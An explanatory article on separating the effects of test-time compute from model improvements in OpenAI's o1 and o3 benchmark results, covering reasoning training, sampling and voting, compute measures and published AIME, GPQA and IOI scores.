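# How much of o1's and o3's benchmark gains came from test-time compute rather than a better model

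## What are o1 and o3, and how do they use extra computation?

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are large language models that write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer a question. OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Both scored far above the company's earlier models on tests of math, science and programming. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), the post that announced o1, reports results on the 2024 AIME, a math competition exam for American high school students. With one attempt at each question, o1 answered 74.4% correctly, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship, answered 9.3%.

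But o1 also did far more computation on each question than GPT-4o did. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Part of the 65-point gap may come from a better model and part from more test-time compute, and published attempts to separate the two have produced conflicting results.

### Tokens and chains of thought

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. To write an answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each token takes a similar amount of computation, so for any one model, the length of the output is a fair guide to how much computation it took.

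OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) introduced GPT-4o on May 13. GPT-4o is a chat model, which answers directly or after brief visible reasoning. The text a model writes while working toward its answer is called a chain of thought. It helps because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. In a long multiplication, for example, a model can write out the partial products, then read them back and build on them, instead of having to produce the result straight away.

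Well before o1, users could get better answers from language models by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the question. The gains from prompting are limited, though, because chat models tend to repeat themselves or stop making progress when they write at great length.

### How reasoning training lengthens the chain

o1 and o3 are reasoning models. Their developers used reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and an algorithm adjusts it toward the attempts that earn a reward. OpenAI (2024), in its system card for o1 (a report on a model's safety tests), describes this training as large-scale and says that it taught the models to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The company has published little else about the procedure, and it hides the raw chains of thought from users.

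*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a fuller public account of the training of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It shows how such training can work, but OpenAI's method may differ in ways that outsiders cannot check.

DeepSeek started from a base model, which had only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. For each training question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its own chain of thought. A program then checked the final answers. In math it compared them with the known solution, and in programming it ran the code against test cases. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The reward took no account of how the model had reasoned or for how long. The algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

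advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the format reward. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens in the correct answers more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. Other terms in the formula keep each adjustment small. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

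The average response of R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained in this way alone, still grew steadily longer over the training run. The likely reason is that chains with a check or a second attempt reach the right answer more often, so the training favors these steps, which take up tokens. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait," "mistake" and "verify" in the chains and found five to seven times as many as at the start. The finished R1 then went through further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly to make its reasoning more readable.

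Developers also influence the length of a model's reasoning by setting a maximum during training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, points out that a chain that hits the limit before reaching its answer earns no reward, even if the reasoning up to that point was valid. A low limit therefore discourages long reasoning. When DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in the training run, response length and accuracy both jumped.

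Length alone does not seem to produce the benefit. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports an experiment that rewarded a small image-reading model directly for longer responses. The responses became considerably longer, but accuracy barely changed. This two-billion-parameter model is very different from o1, so the result is weak evidence about OpenAI's models, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that every extra token is equally useful.

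### Which o1 and which o3

Several versions of these models share a name, so their scores are easy to mix up. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version, and published scores for a stronger o1 that the public could not yet use. It released the full o1 on December 5, 2024.

The first o3 results came out later that month, on December 20. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests named ARC-AGI, had tested an unreleased version now called o3-preview (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, ARC Prize, 2024). The o3 that OpenAI released on April 16, 2025, together with a smaller model named o4-mini, was a different model (OpenAI, 2025). According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that o3-preview handled only text, ran with a level of test-time compute that the released product does not offer, and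 had trained on part of the ARC-AGI-1 material. OpenAI also confirmed that the released version accepts images as well as text and had been tuned for chat and other product uses.

The released o3 and o4-mini also have a reasoning effort setting. Low effort favors speed and shorter chains of thought, while high effort makes the same model reason for longer. Each model therefore has several scores on the same test, depending on the setting. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT.

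### One longer chain or many samples

There are two ways to use more compute on a question. One, called serial compute, is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. Each step can use everything before it, so the model can catch an error and return to an earlier step. On a set of 2024 competition problems, *DeepSeek-R1* reports an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem for R1 and 711 output tokens for GPT-4o. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

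Comparable token counts for o1 are harder to find, but its running time gives a rough idea of how much compute it uses. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that o1-preview took an average of 4.2 minutes per puzzle, compared with 0.3 minutes for GPT-4o. Time also depends on hardware and server load, so this fourteenfold difference only approximates the difference in compute.

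The other way, parallel compute, is to ask the model the same question many times. Because the model picks its tokens partly at random, each run gives a different chain and possibly a different answer. The runs are independent, so one can't build on a good idea from another, but parallel sampling is simple to scale. ARC Prize ran o3-preview with 6 samples per task and then with 1,024. The two methods can be combined, and total compute is roughly the number of samples multiplied by the average length of a chain and the computation per token.

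### From samples to a score

Parallel sampling produces many answers, which must be turned into one score. Suppose the correct answer to a math question is 84, and a model answers it five times and gets 84, 60, 84, 72 and 91. A separate scoring model, trained to estimate whether an answer is right, rates these answers 0.74, 0.81, 0.62, 0.20 and 0.35. The same five answers can receive very different scores depending on how they are combined.

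| Scoring rule | What it counts | Score on this question | Chains per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | the average result of a single answer | 40% | 1 |
| consensus@5 | the most common answer (84) | 100% | 5 |
| reranking | the answer that the scoring model rates highest (60) | 0% | 5, plus the scoring |
| pass@5 | any correct answer among the five | 100% | 5 |

Pass@1 is the simplest of these measures. It is the model's accuracy with one chain per question, though testers often estimate it from many samples. DeepSeek, for instance, draws 64 answers to each AIME question and averages the results. The extra samples only make the estimate steadier.

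Consensus, or majority voting, does use the extra samples to choose an answer. It succeeds here because the wrong answers differ from one another. If the last two samples had also been 60, the vote would have gone to 60 and the score would have dropped to zero, with pass@1 still at 40%. So voting raises the score on questions where the correct answer is the most common one and lowers it on questions where the model keeps making the same mistake. It also needs answers that are easy to match, such as numbers, and is harder to use for programs because two correct ones may have almost no lines in common.

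Reranking depends on how good the scoring model is, and in this example its top-rated answer is wrong. OpenAI used a learned scoring function of this kind to choose among 1,000 samples for each AIME question. Anything that judges which samples are correct is called a verifier. A verifier can be another model or an ordinary program, such as a set of test cases for code.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct, even if no one could tell which one. If c of n samples are correct, testers estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the example, three of the ten possible pairs of answers contain no 84, so pass@2 is 70%. No method of picking one answer from the same k samples can have higher accuracy than pass@k, and without a reliable verifier, the accuracy a user gets may be much lower.

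### The benchmarks

Three of the tests that matter most for o1 and o3 are in mathematics. The AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) has 15 questions, each with a whole-number answer. MATH level 5 is the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a large collection of competition problems. FrontierMath is much more advanced. It has several hundred problems, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that more than 60 mathematicians helped create them.

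GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology that require PhD-level expertise. Codeforces is a programming contest website that gives competitors ratings similar to those of chess players. OpenAI estimated its models' ratings by simulating these contests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming competition for high school students. In 2024, OpenAI's entry had ten hours to solve six problems, with up to 50 submissions per problem. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize uses it to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks.

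### Why a higher score has two possible causes

A score on any of these tests depends on both the model's weights and the compute it may use. Differences in compute hardly mattered in most earlier comparisons of chat models, because the models all answered fairly briefly, but they did matter with o1. The day after o1-preview came out, ARC Prize argued that once test-time compute varies, "there is no objective way to report a single benchmark score." OpenAI had fixed the amount of reasoning in o1-preview at one level and had not told developers what that level was.

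The AIME figures compare o1 with long chains of thought to GPT-4o with short ones. Separating the effect of the better model from that of the extra compute would require testing GPT-4o with as much compute as o1, or o1 with as little as GPT-4o. Neither is straightforward. Researchers can easily sample GPT-4o hundreds of times, but its training did not prepare it to write one very long, useful chain. They can also stop a reasoning model after a few hundred tokens, but its training shaped it to work at length, so a chain that stops early may not contain an answer.

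Reasoning training changes the model's weights so that it writes longer chains of thought. It may also make each token in the chain more useful. The training therefore causes some of the extra compute and improves results partly through it.

GPT-4o and o1 may also differ in other ways. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news report on the launch, notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the new models' size, architecture or training. According to the o1 system card, the sources for the model's initial training include reasoning data, scientific literature and material from private partners, but the card does not say how these differ from GPT-4o's. DeepSeek offers a cleaner comparison because its chat model V3 and its reasoning model R1 were built on the same base model.

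The gains from o1 to o3 are also hard to divide between training and test-time compute. OpenAI says that in developing o3 it increased both the compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning at test time by another order of magnitude.

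## How can two models be compared at equal compute?

A compute-matched comparison gives two models the same test-time compute on each question and then compares their scores. The tester has to choose how to measure compute, usually by the tokens a model writes, the arithmetic operations it performs, the price of its answers or the time a user waits for them. Two models that match on one measure can differ tenfold on another.

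### Tokens and operations

Output tokens are the easiest to count. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) adds up every token a model generates for a question, including drafts and self-criticism that don't appear in the final answer.

A token count ignores the size of the model, though, and a large model does more work for each token than a small one. A more direct measure is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is:

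FLOPs ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and each one takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and only the active parameters, those in that part, count. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion per token. Earlier studies found the rule accurate to within 10%, according to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026).

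The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. This step takes more work as the text grows. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives a formula that includes it:

FLOPs for one token = 2 × active parameters + 4 × layers × width × tokens so far

Width here is the number of attention heads in a layer multiplied by the size of each head. In a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the first term is 100 billion FLOPs for every token. The second term adds about 2.6 million FLOPs for each earlier token, so it is negligible at the start of an answer but exceeds the first term after about 38,000 tokens. Ignoring the prompt, 40 separate answers of 1,000 tokens take about 4.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs in total. A single chain of 40,000 tokens takes about 6.1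 × 10¹⁵, which is 50% more compute for the same number of tokens.

For a single model, token count and FLOPs often agree closely. In an experiment described in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping*, repeatedly interrupting a model's reasoning to check its current answer added 45% to 85% to the token count and 43% to 83% to the FLOPs, depending on the setup.

Differences between models can be much larger. Ouro-2.6B passes each token through its layers four times before producing the next one. According to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), it uses 2.63 times as many FLOPs per token as Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with more parameters. So a tester who knows the token and parameter counts can still get the compute wrong if they don't know how the model processes each token.

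### Why outsiders use tokens or price for OpenAI's models

Outsiders can't calculate FLOPs for GPT-4o, o1 or o3 because OpenAI keeps the models' sizes and architectures secret, so they have to compare tokens and prices.

The token counts come from OpenAI, which bills hidden reasoning as output and gives developers the number of reasoning tokens but not the text. A sample record in OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, so a tester who measured only the visible answer would miss most of the computation.

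In 2026, the hidden part is usually even larger. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) collected token counts and prices for 27 model configurations on seven benchmarks. In runs with reasoning turned on, reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the total cost of input, reasoning and final answer, and more than 99% in several runs. The share also rises with reasoning effort. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, it rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at the next higher setting.

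*CoIn* (2025), which proposes a way to audit these counts, points out that users cannot check them. In July 2026, a developer claimed in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that some of the counts were wrong. The developer had asked many models for single chess moves, so the visible answers were only about four tokens long. For o1, the reported output was nevertheless about twice the number of reasoning tokens, while for o3 the two figures nearly matched. An OpenAI employee passed the report on for investigation. The evidence is far from conclusive, since it consists of users' own logs and includes only 80 calls to o1. But if the claim is right, comparisons based on total output tokens make o1 appear to have used twice as much compute as it did, and testers would do better to use the separate count of reasoning tokens.

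Compute depends on model size as well as token count, so even an accurate count isn't enough to compare two models at equal compute. If o1 uses twice as much compute per token as GPT-4o, a comparison at equal tokens gives o1 twice the compute.

Price is an imperfect measure of compute. A larger model usually costs more per token, but the price also includes the provider's margin and can change when the model does not. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, to $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI called it the "same exact model," and ARC Prize retested o3 and found no difference in performance, as Digitpatrox reported. A fixed dollar budget therefore bought five times as many o3 tokens after the cut as before it. The o3-preview model never had a public price, so ARC Prize used another model's price to estimate its cost. That estimate later rose from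 about $3,000 to possibly $30,000 per task for the most expensive setting, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*.

Costs also depend on how a provider runs the model. When a model generates text, the hardware spends much of its time loading the weights from memory, and one load can serve many requests at once. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, estimated that a million output tokens cost $7.96 when one Nvidia H100 chip handled one request at a time and about $0.06 when it handled many together, assuming the chip rents for $4 an hour. Wani and colleagues found that using open models at cloud prices was 2 to 26 times more expensive than running the same models on their own fully used hardware.

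Providers also charge more for output than for input, because the model generates tokens one at a time but can process a prompt in parallel. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) calculates the effect for a model that reads some material and makes a decision. Letting the model think first multiplied its FLOPs by 2.3 to 4.4, but multiplied the price by 6.5 to 15 when output was priced at five times the rate for input. Price can therefore exaggerate the extra compute that reasoning takes.

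Prices from different years are even harder to compare. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

### Waiting time

Waiting time matters to users but is a poor measure of compute. A provider with enough hardware can run 1,000 samples in parallel, which may take little longer than running one. A comparison at equal time would then give parallel sampling far more compute than a single long chain. On 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times more per question than chat models but took at most about 10 times as long, according to *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025).

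Time also depends on the details of a test. In ARC Prize's testing, o1-preview's average time per puzzle was 14 times GPT-4o's, but its total time for the full set of 400 public puzzles was 140 times GPT-4o's (70 hours versus 30 minutes). ARC Prize does not explain the discrepancy. Limits on how many requests a developer may send at once could account for some of it.

### Two ways to measure the gap

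A tester can run a chat model and a reasoning model at several compute budgets, plot each model's score against compute, and measure the distance between the curves in two ways. The score gap at equal compute is the vertical distance, in percentage points. The compute gap at equal score is the horizontal distance, expressed as how many times more compute the weaker model needs to reach the stronger one's score.

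Over the middle of a benchmark's range, scores often follow a log-linear form:

S = a + b × log₁₀(C)

S is the score, C is the compute per question, a is the score at one unit of compute, and b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute. In this invented example, b is 30 for both models, while a is 10 for the chat model and 25 for the reasoning model.

| Compute per question | Chat model | Reasoning model |
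|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10% | 25% |
| 10 units | 40% | 55% |
| 100 units | 70% | 85% |

The score gap at equal compute is 15 points in every row. To find the compute gap, set the two scores equal. The chat model has to make up 15 points by spending more, and each tenfold increase brings 30, so:

compute gap = 10^(score gap ÷ b) = 10^(15 ÷ 30) ≈ 3.2

The reasoning model scores 55% with 10 units, and the chat model needs about 32 units to do the same.

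A developer might compare the chat model at 1 unit of compute with the reasoning model at 10, and announce a rise from 10% to 55%. The extra compute accounts for 30 points of that 45-point difference, and the better model for 15.

The conversion depends heavily on b. A gap of 15 points corresponds to 32 times the compute if b is 10, but only 1.8 times if b is 60. A tester therefore needs to measure b on the same benchmark, with the same models. The formula also assumes that b is the same for both models. If the reasoning model gained 35 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 30, its lead would grow from 15 points at 1 unit to 20 at 10 units and 25 at 100, so no single figure would describe the gap.

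The same arithmetic shows roughly how much the measurement problems matter. With b at 30, counting one model's tokens twice shifts the comparison by 9 points. An 80% price cut shifts a price-matched comparison by 21 points, more than the gap in the example.

### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis means

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart on which AIME accuracy rises in a roughly straight line as test-time compute increases. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. In the example above, the chat model needs 10 units to reach 40% and 100 units to reach 70%. The 30-point gain to 40% takes 9 extra units, and the next 30-point gain takes 90. Steady progress on such a chart therefore requires exponentially more compute.

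In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that very simple methods also produce the straight line seen in OpenAI's chart for o1. When researchers measured pass@k with up to thousands of samples per problem, the results were close to a straight line between about 20% and 80%. ARC Prize pointed out a similar pattern in an entry that had GPT-4o write as many as 2,048 programs per puzzle. So the straight line in OpenAI's chart is not evidence that o1 uses its compute better than repeated sampling would. Ord guesses that it does, but the chart can't show whether he is right because its compute axis has no numbers.

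Ord distinguishes several ways a new model could improve on an old one. Its curve might shift to the left, so that the compute needed for every score falls by the same factor. It might become steeper, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds more points. Or it might level off at a higher score, so that the new model can reach scores the old one could not reach with any amount of compute. Ord considers a shift to the left the least impressive, because the compute needed for higher scores still rises exponentially. That seems right for very large compute budgets, but the shift can matter a great deal to someone with a fixed budget. In the example above, it accounts for the entire difference between the two models.

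Telling these cases apart requires results for both models over overlapping ranges of compute. If the old model's results stop at 1 unit and the new model's start at 10, comparing them at equal compute requires extending one of the lines and assuming it stays straight.

### Floors and ceilings

No line can stay straight forever, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. The full curve looks more like an S, flat at both ends. On a multiple-choice test, the lower limit is the score from guessing, which is 25% on GPQA Diamond because each question has four options.

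This makes point gaps shrink near 0% and 100% even when the difference between the models stays the same. Suppose both models follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a slope of 30 points per tenfold increase in compute at its midpoint, and the reasoning model always needs 3.2 times less compute to reach the same score. Around the middle, the chat model might score 43% and the reasoning model 57%. With the same compute advantage, the scores would be 95% and about 97% near the top, and 2% and less than 4% near the bottom. Putting the two-point gap near the top into the straight-line formula would give a compute gap of about 1.2 times instead of 3.2.

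Two models with nearly equal scores on an easy test may therefore still differ a lot in efficiency. The compute gap, meanwhile, has no finite value at scores the weaker model can't reach. If that model levels off at 70%, for example, no amount of compute will take it to 85%.

### How the weaker model spends its budget

A chat model that normally writes 500 tokens has no obvious way to use 10,000. The tester could sample 20 answers and take the most common one, or have the model criticize and rewrite a single answer. These methods produce different scores, so the measured gap between the two models depends partly on which method the tester chooses.

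Mirzaei tested this with chat models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from each of two math benchmarks. The models wrote 16 independent answers to every question. Mirzaei took majority votes among smaller groups of these answers to plot a curve of accuracy against tokens, then compared seven other approaches with the curve at the number of tokens each used. No approach was reliably more accurate than majority voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the approach was reliably less accurate.

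All ten had the model inspect its own work. In Self-Refine, for example, the model criticizes and rewrites its answer over several rounds. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a similar method scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting with equal compute. A tester who used the chat model's extra compute on these methods instead of voting would have overstated the reasoning model's lead by about that much. These figures may not apply to GPT-4o, because the models tested were small and the harm from having a model pick the best of its own answers nearly disappeared at the largest size.

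Voting also has limits and may not be the best available method. A gap at equal compute therefore depends on the method the tester used, and a better method could narrow it.

The budget could also go toward a larger model. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, trained models of five sizes on answers from the same teacher model, either with or without its reasoning. At equal size, the models trained on reasoning scored higher in 28 of 40 comparisons, but their outputs were 7 to 15 times longer. At equal FLOPs, larger models with short answers were usually as good or better. The reasoning models caught up only on tasks with open-ended answers, and mainly at 7 billion parameters or more. The ranking can therefore reverse when models are compared at equal compute instead of equal size. However, these were small models imitating a teacher's reasoning, whereas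 o1 learned through reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that a larger GPT-4o would have matched o1.

### Caps on length

Testers often try to equalize budgets by setting a maximum number of tokens, but this can distort the comparison if the limit cuts answers off. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on a set of school math problems with different limits. It scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024. In a separate run with thinking mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all 256 tokens every time, and accuracy was 8.4%.

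Two models with the same limit may still use different amounts of compute. One of Mirzaei's methods, Reflexion, lets a model try again if it labels its answer incorrect. The smallest model labeled all its answers correct, so it never used the additional attempts.

### What a report needs to state

For readers to judge whether a comparison is fair, a report on it should give:

- the exact version of each model, its reasoning effort, the number of samples and the rule for choosing the final answer
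- the measure of compute, and whether it includes hidden reasoning, the prompt and any verifier
- the number of tokens each model actually used, along with the limit, the stopping rule and the share of answers cut off
- for prices, the date and the type of service, since OpenAI sells the same models at different rates for batch and fast processing
- scores at several budgets, with some overlap between the models
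- the margin of error, which Mirzaei puts at roughly 3 to 8 points for a difference measured on 100 questions
- any other differences between the two tests, such as the prompts or the scoring

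## How much did extra samples and the maximum setting add to o1's scores?

OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 leaves out much of this information, including the token counts. But for both o1 and GPT-4o, OpenAI reported AIME and GPQA Diamond scores for single answers and for majority votes among 64 answers, which is enough to work out how much the extra samples contributed.

### Voting among 64 answers on AIME

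OpenAI reports these scores on the 2024 AIME exams:

| | One sample (pass@1) | Vote among 64 (consensus@64) | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 points |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 points |
| Gain from changing the model | 65.1 points | 69.9 points | |

A vote among 64 o1 answers scores 74 points higher than a single GPT-4o answer. Extra samples account for 4.1 of those points (6%) if they are added before the change of model, or 8.9 (12%) if they are added after it.

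OpenAI's announcement lists GPT-4o's score as 12%, or 1.8 questions out of 15, in the text and as 9.3% in the table at the end. The calculations here use 9.3% because the table also has GPT-4o's score with 64 samples, and because *DeepSeek-R1* lists 9.3% too. With 12%, the gain from changing the model would be 62.4 points instead of 65.1, and voting would add only 1.4 points to GPT-4o's score.

The exams are also short. The two 2024 AIME papers have 30 questions in total, so each question is worth 3.3 points. Voting raised GPT-4o's score by about one question and o1's by fewer than three.

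Voting has a fairly similar effect on o1 and GPT-4o when measured in odds, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. It multiplies o1's odds by about 1.7 and GPT-4o's by about 1.5. o1 gains twice as many points, but much of that difference arises because GPT-4o scores near the bottom of the scale, which shrinks point gains more than it affects odds.

The table's columns hold only the number of samples constant, so the 65.1 points still include the effect of o1's longer chains of thought.

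Comparing GPT-4o's 64 samples with o1's single sample gets a little closer to equal compute. At GPT-4o's average length on DeepSeek's competition problems, 64 answers total about 45,500 tokens, roughly five times the length of an average R1 chain. If o1's chains were about as long as R1's, GPT-4o wrote more tokens than o1 and still scored 13.4%, compared with o1's 74.4%. But OpenAI has not said how long o1's chains were on AIME, and tokens from the two models may not take the same amount of compute.

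The early version, o1-preview, rose from 44.6% with one sample to 56.7% with 64 samples. This 12.1-point gain was the largest of the three models, but o1-preview still scored well below o1 with one sample.

The highest AIME score OpenAI reported for o1 is 93%, which came from reranking 1,000 samples per question. That is about 19 points above the score for a single answer and 10 above the score for majority voting, but the reranked and voting results differ in both the number of samples and the way of choosing among them. OpenAI published no comparable figure for GPT-4o, so comparing the 93% with GPT-4o's 9.3% overstates how much of the gain came from a better model.

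### Why voting did not add more

Voting can correct a model's occasional mistakes but not its consistent ones, and later figures suggest that most of o1's results on AIME were consistent. In December 2024, OpenAI released the full o1 along with o1 pro mode, a more expensive version for subscribers. OpenAI measured how often each version solved an AIME question on one attempt and how often it did so on all four of four attempts. According to *Higher Reasoning*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the release, o1 solved 78% of questions on one attempt and 67% on all four.

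In four attempts at each question, o1 got 67% of the questions right every time. That figure would have been only 37% (0.78⁴) if o1 had a 78% chance of solving each question, independently on every attempt. Voting could change the score only on the questions where its answers varied.

Pro mode scored 86% on one attempt and 80% when all four attempts had to be correct. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* says only that pro mode "uses more compute to think harder." *OpenAI's o3* (2024), from the newsletter Interconnects, cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pro mode runs several chains in parallel and picks the most common answer. The scores fit that account. The 8-point gain on one attempt is close to the 8.9 points that voting added in September, and voting should produce a larger gain on the stricter measure, as happened here, because it removes occasional errors. However,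 a longer chain could have had the same effect.

### Voting on GPQA Diamond

On GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, voting helped GPT-4o and o1-preview but barely changed o1's score.

| | One sample | Vote among 64 | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 56.1% | 5.5 points |
| o1-preview | 73.3% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| o1 | 77.3% | 78.0% | 0.7 points |

Changing the model from GPT-4o to o1 adds 26.7 points with one sample and 21.9 with 64 samples. The extra samples therefore narrow the gap on this benchmark, whereas they widened it on AIME. The extra samples also erase o1's four-point lead over o1-preview.

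The effect of voting varied by subject. In biology, it lowered o1's score from 69.2% to 68.4% but raised o1-preview's from 65.9% to 73.7%. In physics, GPT-4o gained 9.1 points and o1 gained 1.4, though o1 was already at 92.8%. Voting may have helped o1 less because its errors on this test were mostly consistent. For instance, if the model lacks a fact that a chemistry question requires, all 64 chains may end in the same wrong option. OpenAI has not published the individual answers, so outsiders can't check this.

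Small differences in these scores may also reflect the details of the test. On the same day as o1, OpenAI (2024) announced o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, and reported a GPQA Diamond score of 53.6% for GPT-4o. That is three percentage points higher than in the o1 table, a difference more than half as large as GPT-4o's gain from voting.

### What the maximal setting added

OpenAI ran o1 at its "maximal test-time compute setting" unless it specified otherwise. The 74.4% on AIME is therefore a single-answer score with as much reasoning as OpenAI's setup allowed. The results table has no column for lower settings, so the only evidence of what the setting contributed is the launch chart, which has one panel for training compute and one for test-time compute.

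The test-time panel shows o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME, so the rise doesn't come from voting among several samples. Instead, o1 probably reasoned for longer as compute increased, although OpenAI did not explain how it varied the compute.

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), reads the unnumbered compute axis as covering almost exactly a hundredfold increase in compute, over which accuracy climbs from roughly 20% to 80%. (He finds about half that slope in the training panel.) In the straight-line form, his reading is:

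accuracy ≈ 80 + 30 × log₁₀(C ÷ C_max)

C is the compute per question and C_max is the compute at the right-hand edge of the panel. With a tenth of the maximum compute, o1 would score about 50%, and with a hundredth, about 20%. If Ord is right, the maximum setting matters far more than voting. Cutting the compute to a tenth would lower o1's score by about 30 points, while taking one sample instead of 64 would lower it by 8.9.

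Ord estimated his figures from a picture, but he points to similar slopes elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, improved at almost the same rate on another set of AIME questions, as did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1. He also notes that scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly for some combinations of model, method and benchmark.

Taking 64 samples uses 64 times as much compute, or about 1.8 factors of ten. Voting therefore added about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute for o1 and about 7 for o1-preview, compared with 30 in the test-time panel. o1 had limited room to improve because it started at 74.4%, but o1-preview started at 44.6% and had plenty. The difference may partly be because voting stops helping once the most common answer is clear, so the last few dozen samples may have added almost nothing. A vote among eight samples might have shown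 a considerably larger gain per tenfold increase.

The budget axis has no numbers, so we can't tell whether even the smallest budget in the panel was larger than GPT-4o's. The 20% at the left-hand edge may therefore not be what o1 would score with GPT-4o's budget.

### Rebuilding the chart with o1-mini

Later in 2024, Hugh Zhang and Celia Chen tried to reproduce the test-time panel from outside OpenAI. They used o1-mini, which developers could already access, and measured its AIME accuracy at different token budgets. Accuracy rose with the budget at first, as in OpenAI's chart, but flattened at around 70%.

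OpenAI reports the same score for o1-mini. The attempt therefore supports the general shape of the launch chart, but shows that the straight line can end well below 100%. It doesn't show where the line ends for o1, a different model that scored higher.

A score can plateau like this even when some of the model's samples contain the remaining answers. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that o1-mini solved 63.3% of the 2024 AIME questions with one sample, plus or minus 6.6 points, but that at least one of eight samples was correct for 83.7% of the questions. The remaining difficulty was often in recognizing which sample was correct.

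Something in the test setup may have lowered those scores. In the same table, o3-mini, a later small model, scores only 49.2% with one sample at medium effort, whereas OpenAI (2025) says that o3-mini matches o1 on AIME at this setting.

### Choosing among 10,000 programs

The method of choosing among samples mattered most at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 given further reinforcement learning on programming problems. The system generated thousands of programs for each problem and had to choose 50 to submit.

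OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the procedure. An IOI problem consists of subtasks that earn points separately, and the system treated each one as its own question:

1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs. (The paper gives this number per subtask in one place and per problem in another.)
2. The model also wrote programs that produced 256 random test inputs, along with programs that checked whether the inputs were valid. An input had to pass at least 75% of these checks.
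3. The system ran the candidates on the inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster.
4. It scored each candidate using a learned scoring function, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public test cases. A cluster's score was the average for its members, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from that cluster.
5. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, rotating among the subtasks and starting with the hardest, until it had used its 50 submissions.

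Clustering does for programs what voting does for numerical answers, because correct programs should produce the same outputs even if their code differs.

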